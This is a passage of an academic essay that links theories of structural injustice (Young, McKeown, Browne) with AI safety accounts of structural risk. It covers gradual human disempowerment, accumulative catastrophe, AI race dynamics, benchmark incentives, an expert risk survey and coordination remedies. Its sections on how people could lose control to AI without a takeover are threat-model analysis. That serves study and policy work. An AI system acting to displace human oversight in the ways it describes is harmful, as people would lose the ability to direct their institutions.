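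That employer has little reason to switch. In the two-firm example, a firm that went back to its recruiter while its rival kept the algorithm would make slightly worse hires. And one employer could not hire everyone the other nine had wrongly rejected. So the applicant's problem is still structural in Young's sense, even though a single decision could solve it for her.

A safety researcher who looks only for sudden breakdowns could miss the exclusion of older workers, since the model may exclude them every day while working normally. An ethicist who checks whether each employer treats groups equally could overlook a fault shared across employers.

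### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Many accounts of catastrophic AI risk involve a system that seizes control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control permanently without any such event, because AI takes over more of their roles. On its account, economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because they need people. Citizens influence them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Even without such action, a country that depends on its people's work has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.

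The process could begin with work. If AI does a job better or more cheaply, a firm that keeps its human staff may lose business to rivals that don't. Firms and workers then have less reason to invest in skills that AI may soon replace, which makes people even less competitive. In the United States, wages make up about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending about 70 per cent of the economy. As wages fall, households have less to spend, and firms have less reason to make what households want. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy devoted mostly to building computing infrastructure and running calculations that serve no human purpose.

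The firms face a collective action problem. A firm that replaces its staff hardly affects its own sales, because its former employees were only a small fraction of its customers. If every firm does the same, many of their customers lose their wages. But if AI-run businesses buy enough to replace the lost sales, the firms might not suffer, and nothing in the market would correct the process.

Culture could similarly come to depend less on people's own work and experience, because AI systems might replace human artists and friends by producing more appealing stories and company. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits has less reason to give its citizens a say than one that relies on income tax and so needs them to earn money. It could also use AI to influence what they believe, which would make it harder for them to organise.

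These changes could reinforce one another. Voters might want the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from AI could use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Governments would then be less likely to slow these changes, and the companies would grow richer.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live well on investments or public payments, but they control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials until people can't afford necessities. Absolute disempowerment is clearly a catastrophe, but Kulveit and colleagues consider relative disempowerment an enormous loss too, because humanity could no longer direct its resources towards its own goals.

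The step from income to political power is plausible but not automatic. Norway has earned a great deal from oil and remained a democracy, though its democracy was already strong before it found the oil. Kulveit and colleagues would probably reply that Norway still needs its people to staff its ministries, army and police, while their argument concerns a state that no longer needs people for those jobs.

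### Who would lose influence first

Kulveit and colleagues mostly write about humanity as a whole and set aside the question of whether present institutions are just. But people wouldn't all lose influence at the same time. Suppose an economy has an income of 100, with 60 from wages and 40 from capital. The poorer half of households own no capital and earn a third of the wages, so they get 20 and the richer half get 80. If AI cuts wages to 30 and raises capital income to 70, and each half earns the same share of wages as before, the poorer half get 10 and the richer half get 90.

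Humans still receive all the income, so a measure of humanity's total share would show no loss. Yet half of all households have lost half their income and probably most of their bargaining power at work. People with savings could hold out for better terms, as the bargaining models suggest, while people who live on wages couldn't. The early stages might therefore look like an ordinary increase in inequality, which AI ethicists would notice sooner than someone watching for humanity's loss of control.

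The garment trade also casts doubt on the idea that being needed gives people influence. Factories can't run without the women who sew, but employers don't have to listen to particular workers because they can replace any one of them and punish those who organise. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies which depended on people have still committed atrocities. They claim only that such societies eventually collapse if they fail to meet basic human needs. That limit protects a population as a whole much better than its poorest members.

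On the safety account, the people who benefit now may later lose out. Shareholders might own the companies on paper while AI systems made decisions too quickly and in too much detail for them to follow. Eventually, perhaps no human group would benefit. Young's definition, read strictly, would then no longer apply, though Wolff's four elements still could.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would stay so passive. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that could slow or reverse the process. People who lose work or status may form movements, demand new laws or refuse to use a technology. In his view, the scenario gives too little weight to conflict and collective action and presents technology as though it developed by itself and society merely adapted.

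Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would weaken strikes, boycotts and regulation as forms of resistance. If workers produce 60 of an economy's 100 units of output, a general strike can reduce output by up to 60 units. If AI has cut their contribution to 5, the same strike can reduce it by at most 5. They also expect the pressures on the economy, culture and the state to undermine resistance in any one of the three.

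This answers the charge that Kulveit and colleagues forgot about resistance, but it doesn't settle when people would resist. Strikes would still be powerful in the early stages, when many people had already lost something and could see more losses coming. The argument holds only if people miss that opportunity, whether because the change is too gradual, because they disagree about it, or because enough of them are doing well. Any of these could happen, but Kulveit and colleagues don't show that one of them must.

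Jedlička doesn't think conflict would necessarily make the future safer. He uses "social singularity" for a sudden break in social life caused by the expectation that extremely powerful AI is coming. He compares it to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly think a bank is failing withdraw their money and so make it fail. The expectation of powerful AI could similarly cause serious upheaval before the technology arrived, or even if it never did.

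### Ordinary harms that add up

Kasirzadeh, who criticised fairness measures for leaving out structural injustice, has also proposed that smaller harms could build up to an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently prevents humanity from recovering. She contrasts this "accumulative" risk with "decisive" risk, in which a single event, such as an AI takeover, causes the catastrophe.

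Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" scenario (2025), as Jedlička summarises it, includes manipulation by AI assistants, digital and biological security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and rights violations. None of these harms would end civilisation by itself, but together they would weaken the systems that normally help a society recover, until a chain of crises caused an irreversible collapse.

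Small changes in a society's safeguards could greatly raise its risk of collapse. Suppose a society has five independent safeguards, such as courts, a free press and reliable public services, and each has a 90 per cent chance of stopping a crisis from turning into collapse. All five would fail together in one crisis in 100,000. If AI-related harms lowered each chance to 70 per cent, each safeguard would still work most of the time, but all five would fail together in about one crisis in 400. With one crisis a year for 50 years, the risk of collapse would rise from 0.05 per cent to about 11 per cent.

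The safeguards might not be independent, which would increase the danger. If courts, newspapers and emergency services all relied on the same AI model, one fault could disable several at once. This shared reliance, known as algorithmic monoculture, could therefore speed up the accumulation.

Jedlička makes the same objection about resistance here. In the example, people could respond to a near miss by restoring the safeguards to 90 per cent, which would lower the risk again. The accumulative account holds only if damage builds up faster than people repair it. That could happen if the damage weakened their ability to notice problems and cooperate, as loss of trust might. Having many harms at once doesn't guarantee this, so it needs to be investigated in each case.

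A collapse might also not be permanent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, cites an argument that civilisation is extremely unlikely to collapse and never recover. If that is right, the perfect storm could be a catastrophe without being an existential one. Kasirzadeh's account would still give good reason to worry about accumulating harms, but it would have a much weaker claim to describe a second route to extinction or something equally final.

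Grey and Segerie also distinguish decisive systemic risks from accumulative ones, which include mass unemployment, concentrated power and the erosion of reliable knowledge. They list algorithmic bias in hiring among individual and local harms. That classification makes sense for one employer but is less convincing if many employers' models share a bias against older workers. Such a bias can look local because researchers have examined one institution at a time.

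If Kasirzadeh is right, work on surveillance or unfair economic disruption is also work on preventing catastrophe. This helps AI ethicists show people who care only about the largest risks that these concerns matter. But it could also make an injustice seem important only when it threatens everybody. A medical score that gives black and Hispanic women worse advice after a caesarean is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and it would be unjust even if it did not destabilise society.

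### A correct forecast that does harm

Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues (2019), in *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues*, made an early attempt to bring the safety account into AI ethics. Citing Zwetsloot and Dafoe, they argue that AI ethics mostly takes an "agency" approach, which means improving the technology or holding a particular person or company responsible. They think this approach misses harms that come from AI's interaction with politics and the economy, though they don't reject it. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, for example, a company used personal data from Facebook for political advertising. Regulators concentrated on the improper sharing of data, which left others free to use AI for targeted political messages.

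Their main example is a hypothetical system that predicts harvests. It correctly forecasts that in five years maize yields will fall by 20 per cent in a region that grows a tenth of the world's maize, a loss of only 2 per cent of the world's supply. But growers might hoard grain once they expected higher prices, and countries might ban exports, as several large maize exporters did in 2008. Food could then become too expensive for poor people far from the region. A powerful country that expected poor harvests might also try to seize a weaker neighbour's farmland.

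The forecast is accurate, and nobody has to misuse the system in the ordinary sense. Hoarding is a collective action problem, because each grower protects itself but together they worsen the shortage. The annexation resembles the conflicts that Jervis studied. The people who go hungry are already poor, so the harm meets Wolff's most obvious condition for injustice. The example therefore combines the mechanism studied in AI safety with the victims of concern in AI ethics. Because it is invented, it shows how the two could combine but not how often they do.

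Schim van der Loeff and colleagues suggest giving such forecasts only to suitable organisations, under conditions, instead of selling them to the highest bidder. This could limit speculation, but it would also give considerable power to whoever chose the recipients. A poor country that received no warning might be worse off than if everyone had seen the forecast. The paper's structural approach explains why the harm could occur without a malfunction, but it offers little guidance on who should have a say in preventing it. Young's attention to domination would have helped to address that question.

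### Mapping the two literatures

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked for common ground between AI ethics and AI safety research. They collected 1,770 AI ethics papers from two leading conferences and 1,780 AI safety papers from an earlier survey and the websites of research groups and individuals. They used software to compare the words and general meaning of the titles and abstracts. One of the researchers then gave each paper up to three labels for the risks it discussed and up to three for the solutions.

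The ethics papers typically used words such as "disparity" and "injustice", while the safety papers used words such as "catastrophic" and "backdoor" (a hidden way to manipulate a model). Ethics researchers often involved affected people in their studies, but safety researchers almost never did. The two sets of papers have become more similar over time, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that some of the recent similarity may come from scientists using AI tools that make their writing more alike, which would be a small case of monoculture.

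They found seven kinds of risk that both fields study: systems that people can't interpret, badly specified requirements, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, secrecy about data, data that change after training, and malicious use. They call problems of this sort "bridging problems" and think that working on them together is more promising than trying to unite the two communities or their moral outlooks. They also prefer this to open hostility, avoiding the disagreement, or attending the same meetings while pursuing separate agendas.

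Ethics and safety researchers can study the same topic with different aims. Ethics researchers often want a system to explain its decisions so that people can challenge them and hold someone accountable after a failure. Safety researchers more often want to understand a model's inner workings so that they can prevent the failure. A method that shows an engineer which part of a network caused a decision may not help a rejected applicant appeal it.

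The seven categories also provide little evidence of whether the fields share an account of structural harm. Weak governance comes closest to showing a shared account, since it includes the lack of international coordination that allows a race to continue. The researchers read only titles and abstracts, which may not reveal whether an author blames competition, past injustice or a technical fault. Their sample also omits philosophical work on ethics published elsewhere and blog posts on safety, such as Clarke and Whittlestone's on structural risk. The survey is therefore better evidence of overlapping topics than of agreement about causes.

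Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask whether one framework could place today's AI bias and a future loss of control on a single scale, along which power becomes more unequal and people lose the ability to direct their own lives. Gradual disempowerment fits this idea well, because workers without savings could lose influence long before others do. A sudden disaster in a race between developers fits it less well, because it could kill people who had held equal power until then.

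Correlated errors might be a better problem for the two fields to work on together than devising a single scale for every risk. Researchers could record which models failed on which people or tasks. Ethicists could use that record to find people whom every model fails, and safety researchers could use it to find faults that several models share. Both would need the same data even if they disagreed about which failures mattered most. Gradual disempowerment would be harder to study together, because the researchers would first have to decide whether to measure humanity's total influence or how that influence is divided.

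## Who is responsible when no one is to blame

The word "responsible" has two common meanings. A driver is responsible for a crash if it was his fault, while a teacher is responsible for her class because looking after it is her job, even if nothing has gone wrong. Iris Marion Young uses this difference to explain how people can be responsible for a structural injustice that none of them intended or could have prevented alone.

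Young calls the usual approach to responsibility the liability model. Under this model, a person or organisation is responsible for a harm if they caused it, acted voluntarily and knew enough about the situation. Coercion or excusable ignorance reduces or removes the blame. Young would keep this model for cases such as factory managers who hire thugs to beat workers. She adds a social connection model, in which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process has a responsibility to join with others to change it.

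### How the two models differ

One of the five differences Young describes between the models is that the liability model isolates the guilty, since finding one person at fault usually clears everyone else. Under the social connection model, a court that convicts the thugs and the managers has not settled what the clothing brands and their customers ought to do.

The liability model also treats normal conditions as acceptable and a wrong as a departure from them, so compensation can put things back as they were. In a structural injustice, however, the normal conditions are part of the problem. Unemployment is normally high where sweatshops operate, so even if no one breaks a rule, each bad job attracts several applicants, and those who get one tend not to complain.

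Young's model is mainly forward-looking. Unlike a robbery, which is over by the time anyone looks for the robber, a sweatshop will go on doing harm until somebody changes how the trade works. Young admits that her model differs from blame in emphasis, because punishment can also deter future wrongs.

Responsibility in her model is also shared, in a sense she takes from the philosopher Larry May. Each person individually bears part of it, but nobody can work out how large each part is. This differs from collective responsibility, which a corporation can have even when none of its employees is responsible.

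The last difference is that people can meet this responsibility only by acting together. A shopper who boycotts every suspect brand won't change conditions in the factories. She has to persuade other people and work with them to change laws, contracts or habits, which is why Young also calls this kind of responsibility political.

Young also gives victims a share of the responsibility. Garment workers have the strongest interest in ending sweatshop conditions, and they know the factories and one another. She cites research suggesting that monitoring schemes run by employers often fail, or harm workers, when workers have no real part in them. But where employers can punish anyone who organises, workers need outsiders to publicise their complaints and pressure the people blocking a union.

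All of this depends on Young's view that duties of justice come from taking part in the same social processes. She disagrees both with philosophers who think people owe justice only to their fellow citizens and with those who think we owe the same to every human being. On her view, an American shopper can have duties of justice towards a seamstress in the Philippines. Similarly, someone who uses a chatbot could share responsibility for how its developer treats the people who label its training data, wherever they live.

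### Who should do most

Nearly everyone contributes to many unjust processes, and no one has time to work on them all. Young acknowledged this problem in 2005 but left it for later. In her 2011 book she suggests four grounds for dividing the work, which *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* summarises as how much power people have, how much the injustice privileges them, how much interest they have in ending it, and how well they can work with others.

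In the garment trade, the big brands have the most power, and shoppers are privileged because they get cheap clothes. Workers have the greatest interest in change. Organisations that buy in bulk have collective ability, because they can set labour standards for what they buy more easily than thousands of shoppers who have never met. In 2003, for example, Milwaukee's city council voted unanimously to buy clothing for city staff only from manufacturers that met certain labour standards.

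If ten employers share a hiring model and therefore reject the same older applicants, the employers and the model's developer have the power to change the model. The younger applicants it favours are privileged, perhaps without knowing it. The rejected applicants have the greatest interest in change but may not know about one another, so a trade union might be better placed to act.

These grounds often point to different people, and Young gives no formula for weighing them. In the AI race, bystanders have a very strong interest in safety but little power, while a developer has much more power and may profit from moving fast. Expecting as much from the bystanders as from the developer would be unreasonable, but Young's account supports this judgement only if power counts for more than interest. She does say power is an important factor in how much responsibility someone has.

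### When people do nothing

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum objects that Young can't keep blame out of her model, because forward-looking responsibility turns into liability if people don't act on it in time. In Browne and McKeown's collection, Jude Browne quotes Nussbaum's argument that someone who ought to take up a responsibility and doesn't is guilty of not having acted once the time for acting has passed.

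*Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* develops a similar objection by imagining that well-off consumers do nothing about sweatshops for twenty years while millions of people suffer. If nobody can hold this failure against them, they had little incentive to act. Ignoring past failures would also be unfair to others, because a country that wasted its money on weapons could say it was too poor to improve working conditions and leave more of the cost to countries that had been careful. But if the consumers' past failure counts against them, Young's model becomes much more like the liability model.

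Browne defends Young by returning to Rosa, the London tenant, who may contribute slightly to thousands of other injustices, just as she does to the housing shortage. If Rosa were guilty of every injustice she failed to address, everyone else would be guilty too, and Browne thinks this would make politics impossible. Young also says that responsibilities, unlike duties, leave people considerable discretion over how to meet them.

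Browne therefore proposes that political responsibility is imperfect, an idea she develops from a passing remark by philosopher Jeffrey Reiman. She compares it to Amartya Sen's view of human rights. Sen holds that nobody can do everything that other people's rights require, but each of us must seriously consider what we can do and choose sensibly.

This is a good answer for Rosa, who can campaign for cheaper housing without being at fault for neglecting sweatshops. But it doesn't fully answer Nussbaum. A person who never does anything about any injustice has failed to meet even an imperfect responsibility, and it is hard to see why we couldn't blame her for that. The defence is also weaker for those with a lot of power over one problem. A company whose main business is building advanced AI can't plausibly excuse neglecting the dangers of AI by pointing to all the other injustices that need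 attention.

### If someone else would have done it anyway

Young has another reason for thinking that liability won't work for structural injustice. She holds that a person is liable for a harm only if acting differently would have prevented or reduced it. Most contributors to a structural harm don't meet this condition, the single-agent counterfactual.

According to *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, lawyers and legal theorists widely reject the requirement that a person's act must have made the difference to a harm for that person to be liable. Suppose Alice and Helen each light a fire big enough to burn down Tony's house, and the two fires join. Neither made the difference, because the other fire would have destroyed the house anyway. Both are still liable, since otherwise Tony would have no claim against anybody.

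Christian Barry and Kate Macdonald give a similar example, which Browne discusses. Ten people push a rock down a hill onto a car, although five could have moved it. Under one legal test, a person's act counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the harm. Any pusher could have moved the rock with four of the others, but those four could not have moved it without her, so every pusher counts as a cause.

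Browne replies that the people pushing the rock are easy to identify, so the liability model already covers them, whereas Rosa's contribution is untraceable. That seems right about Rosa, but leading AI developers are few and well known. Suppose each of three developers would cause a disaster if it finished first. The one that finishes first can't excuse itself by saying that another would have caused the same disaster. The others might also be partly liable if their speed gave the winner a reason to cut corners.

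So a risk can be structural in the AI safety sense while particular firms are still liable for it. If one developer stopped and the danger stayed much the same, stopping one developer would be a poor remedy, but that developer could still have done something wrong.

Young also objects to blame on practical grounds, because people who feel accused become defensive and look for someone else to accuse. *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* replies that blaming companies such as Nike helped the anti-sweatshop campaign win over consumers. Both claims are plausible, but neither side tests its claim systematically.

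### Pure, avoidable and deliberate injustice

Maeve McKeown thinks Young's account lets powerful people off too lightly, and in Browne and McKeown's collection she divides structural injustice into three kinds. It is pure if it is unintended and unforeseeable and no agents can remedy it. It is avoidable if people could foresee it and some agents could remedy it but don't. It is deliberate if powerful agents who could remedy it keep it going because they benefit.

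Young presents Sandy's housing problem as a pure structural injustice, but McKeown argues that it is avoidable. She cites Matthew Desmond's study of evictions in Milwaukee, which found that 90 per cent of landlords in American housing courts have lawyers and 90 per cent of tenants don't. A programme in the South Bronx gave families legal aid between 2005 and 2008 and prevented eviction in 86 per cent of cases. We don't know how many of those families would have kept their homes without a lawyer, which limits what the figure shows, but it suggests that a government could do a good deal to help tenants without redesigning the whole housing market.

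McKeown's example of deliberate injustice is the garment trade, where she says multinational companies keep wages low through lobbying, weak codes of conduct and industry standards that they write themselves. She doubts that there are any pure cases. Climate change is a candidate because, although governments and companies could do far more than they do, stopping it may require replacing an economic system that depends on constant growth. But it fits her definition poorly, because a pure injustice must be unforeseeable and scientists have foreseen climate change for decades. She seems to care more about whether anyone has the power to stop an injustice than about whether anyone could have foreseen it.

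The kind of injustice determines who deserves blame. McKeown holds that agents are morally responsible for an injustice if they could remedy it but fail to, or if they deliberately maintain it. Young thought that everyone connected to a structural injustice has a responsibility that doesn't involve blame.

Power also depends on people who are not obviously involved. McKeown borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg, in which a teacher has power over students because their parents, universities and employers take her grades seriously. Likewise, a landlord can evict a tenant because courts and police will enforce the eviction. An AI developer needs investors, suppliers of computing power and governments that allow it to operate, so they may bear some responsibility for what it does.

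Browne disagrees with this division of structural injustice. Because she reserves the term for untraceable harms, she would treat much of what McKeown calls deliberate structural injustice as ordinary wrongdoing. She is more interested in how an untraceable injustice can become traceable. Fifty years ago, people didn't know that their ordinary activities were changing the climate. Research then linked the harm to those activities, which made some of them morally questionable, and governments can go on to ban them. Browne adds that a traceable injustice can become untraceable, for instance when people hand decisions to neural networks whose workings they can't follow.

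The disagreement is partly about words, because Browne and McKeown could both blame a company that lobbies to keep wages down. But McKeown's terms have a practical advantage, because they let us blame the company and still say that the pressure on its rivals has to change. If we stop calling an injustice structural once we find a culprit, we may forget that a competitor could take the culprit's place.

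### Processes that continue whoever takes part

In the AI safety paper *TASRA* (2023), the computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell classify large-scale risks from AI by whose actions lead to the risk, whether those people act as a unit, and whether they mean to do harm. One of their categories is diffusion of responsibility, where many people create or use the technology and no one in particular is accountable for the result.

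One of their fictional stories could have come from AI ethics. Scientists release a program that answers questions about people using information that is public or for sale, and employers use it to ask whether an applicant is likely to be arrested in the next year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find jobs, some of them turn to crime, and the predictions start to look right. The story describes the same sort of feedback loop as the model of police patrols, and its victims are a disadvantaged group.

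Critch had described the mechanism more generally in a 2021 essay on "robust agent-agnostic processes", which have many participants and lead to the same outcome regardless of who plays which role. For example, if competition forces companies to automate, replacing a chief executive with a more cautious one won't prevent it. Waltz made much the same claim about states.

If the AI race were a perfect example of such a process, it would be hard to blame anyone for it. But a process that doesn't depend on who fills each role may still depend on what they do there. A new regulator with the same powers as the last one might achieve no more, while one with the power to bind every developer might end the race. People in a role still make decisions, hence the complaint that calling the Uber engineers' choice an accident, or a product of bad incentives, excuses it. Like Alice, the engineers can't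 clear themselves by saying others would have done the same.

### What kind of injustice the AI race would be

Not everyone will agree that the race is an injustice. If bystanders are right to call it one, which of McKeown's labels applies depends on what the leading developers can foresee, what they could change, and what they gain.

The race can't be a pure structural injustice on McKeown's definition, because its dangers are foreseeable. Developers write policies about catastrophic risk, and Anthropic cited pressure from rivals as a reason for weakening its own policy. A defender of the label could ignore foresight, as McKeown seems to do with climate change, and say that no developer has the power to end the race. That is true of each developer alone, but several might be able to end it together.

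McKeown doesn't say whether the capacity to remedy an injustice has to belong to one agent. If it does, a race between many equal rivals would never be avoidable. But if it can belong to any number of people acting together, almost every structural injustice is avoidable, since everyone together could change nearly anything. A sensible reading would count a group's capacity only if the group is small enough that its members could realistically reach an agreement and keep it.

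On that reading, the present race looks avoidable. A few firms lead it, and they and their governments can talk to one another. The 2026 pauses suggest that a large developer can slow down for a while without being ruined. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, one team's switch to complete safety helps much more in a two-team race than in a crowded one, provided its rival can see and trust the switch. It is therefore easier to blame a developer for failing to slow down when it has few rivals.

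The strongest objection is that an agreement might need the cooperation of a hostile state or of a firm that refuses to join. If so, the other firms have less capacity to stop the race than the number of leading firms suggests. They could still act, for example by supporting rules that would bind both them and their competitors, and they could be to blame if they did nothing.

The race is deliberate only if developers keep it going because they benefit from it. They clearly benefit from selling AI, but they may not benefit from racing. Two evenly matched developers would both gain from ending the race, so neither has a reason to preserve it. A developer that is well ahead might have one.

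The best evidence of a deliberate injustice would be a developer working to defeat a rule that would bind all its competitors equally. This would not be conclusive, because the developer might sincerely think the rule was badly designed. Anthropic has said that outside bodies should judge the safety of every leading developer's systems. That is some evidence against accusing it of deliberate injustice, though supporting a rule in principle requires little sacrifice.

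"Avoidable" therefore seems the best label for the race as a whole, but it doesn't have to fit every participant. One firm might be trying to preserve the race while another looks for a way out, and a small firm might have no real influence. We would then have reason to blame them differently.

### Benchmarks as an avoidable injustice

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) applies McKeown's labels to benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI systems. High scores bring a developer prestige, customers and trust, so researchers build systems to do well on the popular tests.

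Those tests are often poor. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, which found that more than half either used a disputed definition of what they were meant to measure or didn't define it at all. Slightly under half came with no evidence or argument that they measured it. Another study of 20 sets of test questions found that several had too many questions about men and Western places. A developer that wants a high score therefore has little reason to pay for data about other parts of the world.

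The paper connects these problems to Young's earlier work on oppression, which she divided into five types. It finds four of them in benchmarking:

- exploitation, because many researchers' work improves scores from which large companies profit most;
- marginalisation, because some laboratories can't afford to compete and work on less widely represented languages gets little attention;
- powerlessness, because users have to trust scores that they can't check, and most researchers have little say over which tests count;
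- cultural imperialism, because people treat a test made from one point of view as a neutral standard.

Branford and Kraft leave out Young's fifth type, violence, though they think benchmarks may contribute to it indirectly.

They see signs of a pure structural injustice, since no one designed the whole system and most researchers mean well. But they classify it as avoidable because critics have made the harms known and influential companies could change how testing works. They also describe conduct that looks more deliberate. OpenAI helped pay for FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark created by Epoch AI, and both organizations kept the funding secret until OpenAI announced a model that did well on the benchmark. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train the model on it. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise, but it shows why a company shouldn't have so much influence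 over a test of its own models.

Branford and Kraft argue that the injustice is avoidable because powerful companies could change the system, but they don't identify a change that one company could make without losing customers to rivals with better scores. If only a joint change would work, the companies face a collective action problem much like the AI race. Some of the harms they describe also probably don't belong in the same category as Sandy's. A small laboratory that gets less attention than it deserves has a complaint, but the case is stronger for badly paid workers who label test data, or for people whose language AI systems handle poorly because hardly anyone tests for it.

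### What experts expect, and from whom

The debate so far has been among philosophers and AI researchers, but *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how a larger group of specialists would assign responsibility. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The study is linked to MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

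The experts considered 24 risks, but rated the severity of only those they knew about. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely each was by 2030. For example, if an expert gave 5, 15, 25, 35 and 20 points to the five levels, the risk's average severity would be 3.5.

Competitive dynamics, the study's name for race dynamics, scored 3.49 if companies and governments carried on as before. It tied for the highest score with dangerous capabilities and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. The concentration of power and unfair distribution of benefits came next, at 3.47, so a concern about inequality ranked almost as high as race dynamics. That concern was about who gains from AI in general, not about biased decisions, and discrimination was not among the five most severe risks.

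On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Their estimate fell to about 7 per cent if companies and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. "Catastrophe" covered several kinds of harm, including more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion. Even if we valued each life at only $1 million, a million deaths would be ten times as bad as that loss. These figures are therefore not estimates of the chance of mass death.

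Saeri and colleagues also asked how vulnerable different groups were to each risk and how responsible they were for dealing with it, again on scales from 1 to 5. For nearly every risk, users and members of the public affected by AI had median scores of 4 or 5 for vulnerability, but the affected public scored only 2 or 3 for responsibility on most risks. Developers of general-purpose AI scored 4 or 5 for responsibility on nearly all risks and typically 3 or 4 for vulnerability. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 or 5 for responsibility on most risks.

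Saeri and colleagues point out that this kind of gap is not unusual. Passengers are the most vulnerable to a plane crash, but engineers and regulators have to prevent it. But in aviation, compulsory standards and liability give the people responsible a reason to be careful, and similar measures for AI are new or missing. A developer that spends more on safety pays the full cost, while most of the benefit goes to others.

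Most of the experts' ratings fit Young's view that powerful agents should do more, but they give less support to her view that victims share responsibility. One expert wrote that affected people lack the power to reduce the risks and that "assigning responsibility to them risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability". Young would agree that workers shouldn't have to fix sweatshops alone. But experts who rate the public's responsibility as low may also be less likely to ask what the public wants done, and the panel consisted of specialists, not people chosen because AI had harmed them.

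Saeri and colleagues also warn of an "accountability sink", in which responsibility shared by many ends up belonging to nobody. This is a serious problem for Young's model because she says nobody can measure each person's share. Her four grounds help by identifying who should do the most, and McKeown goes further by saying when those people deserve blame.

One limit of the study is that it asked about responsibility as a whole, without separating who could act, who ought to act and whose action would make the difference. Young and McKeown disagree on these distinctions. The study's experts may also be more worried than most, because some volunteered and all of them rated risks in their own fields. Research on forecasting has found that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do. About 79 per cent of the study's experts came from Europe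 or North America.

Another MIT FutureTech study examined which AI risks 200 large companies acknowledge. Many acknowledged discrimination, but almost none acknowledged competitive dynamics. One possible reason is that a company can often address a biased hiring program by itself, whereas acknowledging an AI race would mean admitting to a danger that it may be helping to create and can't end alone. A more innocent reason is that a company that only buys AI may not see the race as its concern. Disclosures are also weak evidence of what companies believe, because companies write them with regulators, investors and lawsuits in mind.

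## What each account would change, and where the remedies conflict

AI safety researchers mostly want competitors to agree on limits that would reduce structural risk, while theorists of structural injustice want to move money and power to the people the present arrangement harms.

### Agreeing to hold back

Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that when a situation pushes people into taking risks, coordinated changes in behaviour are often the most effective policy and sometimes the only one. Coordination requires the parties to have a sufficiently similar understanding of the problem and to agree on where to draw the line. They also need the technical means to check that everyone respects the line and the political means to punish anyone who doesn't.

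Penalties can partly make up for poor checking. In the race game between two developers, each gets 3 if both take care, but one that secretly races gets 4. A fine above 1 would remove the temptation if inspectors caught every cheat, but the fine would have to exceed 2 if they caught half, and 10 if they caught one in ten. Few firms could pay a fine of more than 10, which is two and a half times the 4 a cheat could get, so a pact needs reasonably good inspection as well as penalties.

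Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can meet these conditions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think the usual obstacle there is regulators' lack of resources and competence. Coordination between countries is harder because no authority stands above them, as Waltz emphasised. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that countries have sometimes managed it, at least for a while. Their examples are the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which the United States left in 2002, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

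The Montreal Protocol is the more encouraging example. Governments agreed to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals used in products such as refrigerators and aerosol cans. Scientists had identified the chemicals, and the treaty listed them and set limits. Relatively few companies made them, which made monitoring easier, and members restricted trade in them with countries that had not joined.

The protocol shows that rivals can agree to stop doing something profitable, but a similar agreement on AI would be harder to reach. A developer that slows down may have nothing else to sell, whereas chemical companies could sell substitutes. Researchers also still disagree about how to measure a model's danger, while governments can measure a gas in tonnes.

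### Shifting resources and power

A pact of this kind could leave everyone's share of the benefits unchanged. Young and the writers who follow her see those shares, and the power behind them, as a large part of the problem. Besides using a better measure of illness, a structural remedy for the hospital algorithm would address the unequal spending behind the scores and give patients some say in what the scores are for.

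People who benefit from an arrangement seldom volunteer to change it, so Young relies heavily on organised pressure. Garment workers can form unions, and people far away can give them money and publicity. She thinks working through the state is often effective, though not the only way. The aim is to change background conditions that people treat as normal.

Zhang and Anette Hosoi's *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) uses a model to compare changing such conditions with changing an algorithm. In the model, a bank lends to every applicant whose probability of paying on time, π, is at or above a threshold. Paying on time raises a borrower's π by k, because it builds credit and wealth. Paying late lowers it by ck, where c is the severity of the penalty. If the bank refuses an applicant, her π doesn't change.

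A borrower's expected change is therefore

kπ − ck(1 − π),

which is positive only if π is greater than c/(1 + c). If c is 1, lending on average helps people above 50 per cent and harms people below it. The expected gain also grows with π. If k is 10 percentage points, someone at 90 per cent gains 8 points on average, someone at 60 per cent gains 2, and someone at 40 per cent, whom the bank refuses, gains nothing. A group that starts with better chances can therefore pull further ahead although the bank applies one rule to everyone.

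Zhang and Hosoi conclude that, under certain conditions, any common threshold either preserves the inequality or harms the better-off group without helping the other. For instance, the bank could stop the gap from growing by refusing everyone a loan, but this would only hurt the people who would have gained from one.

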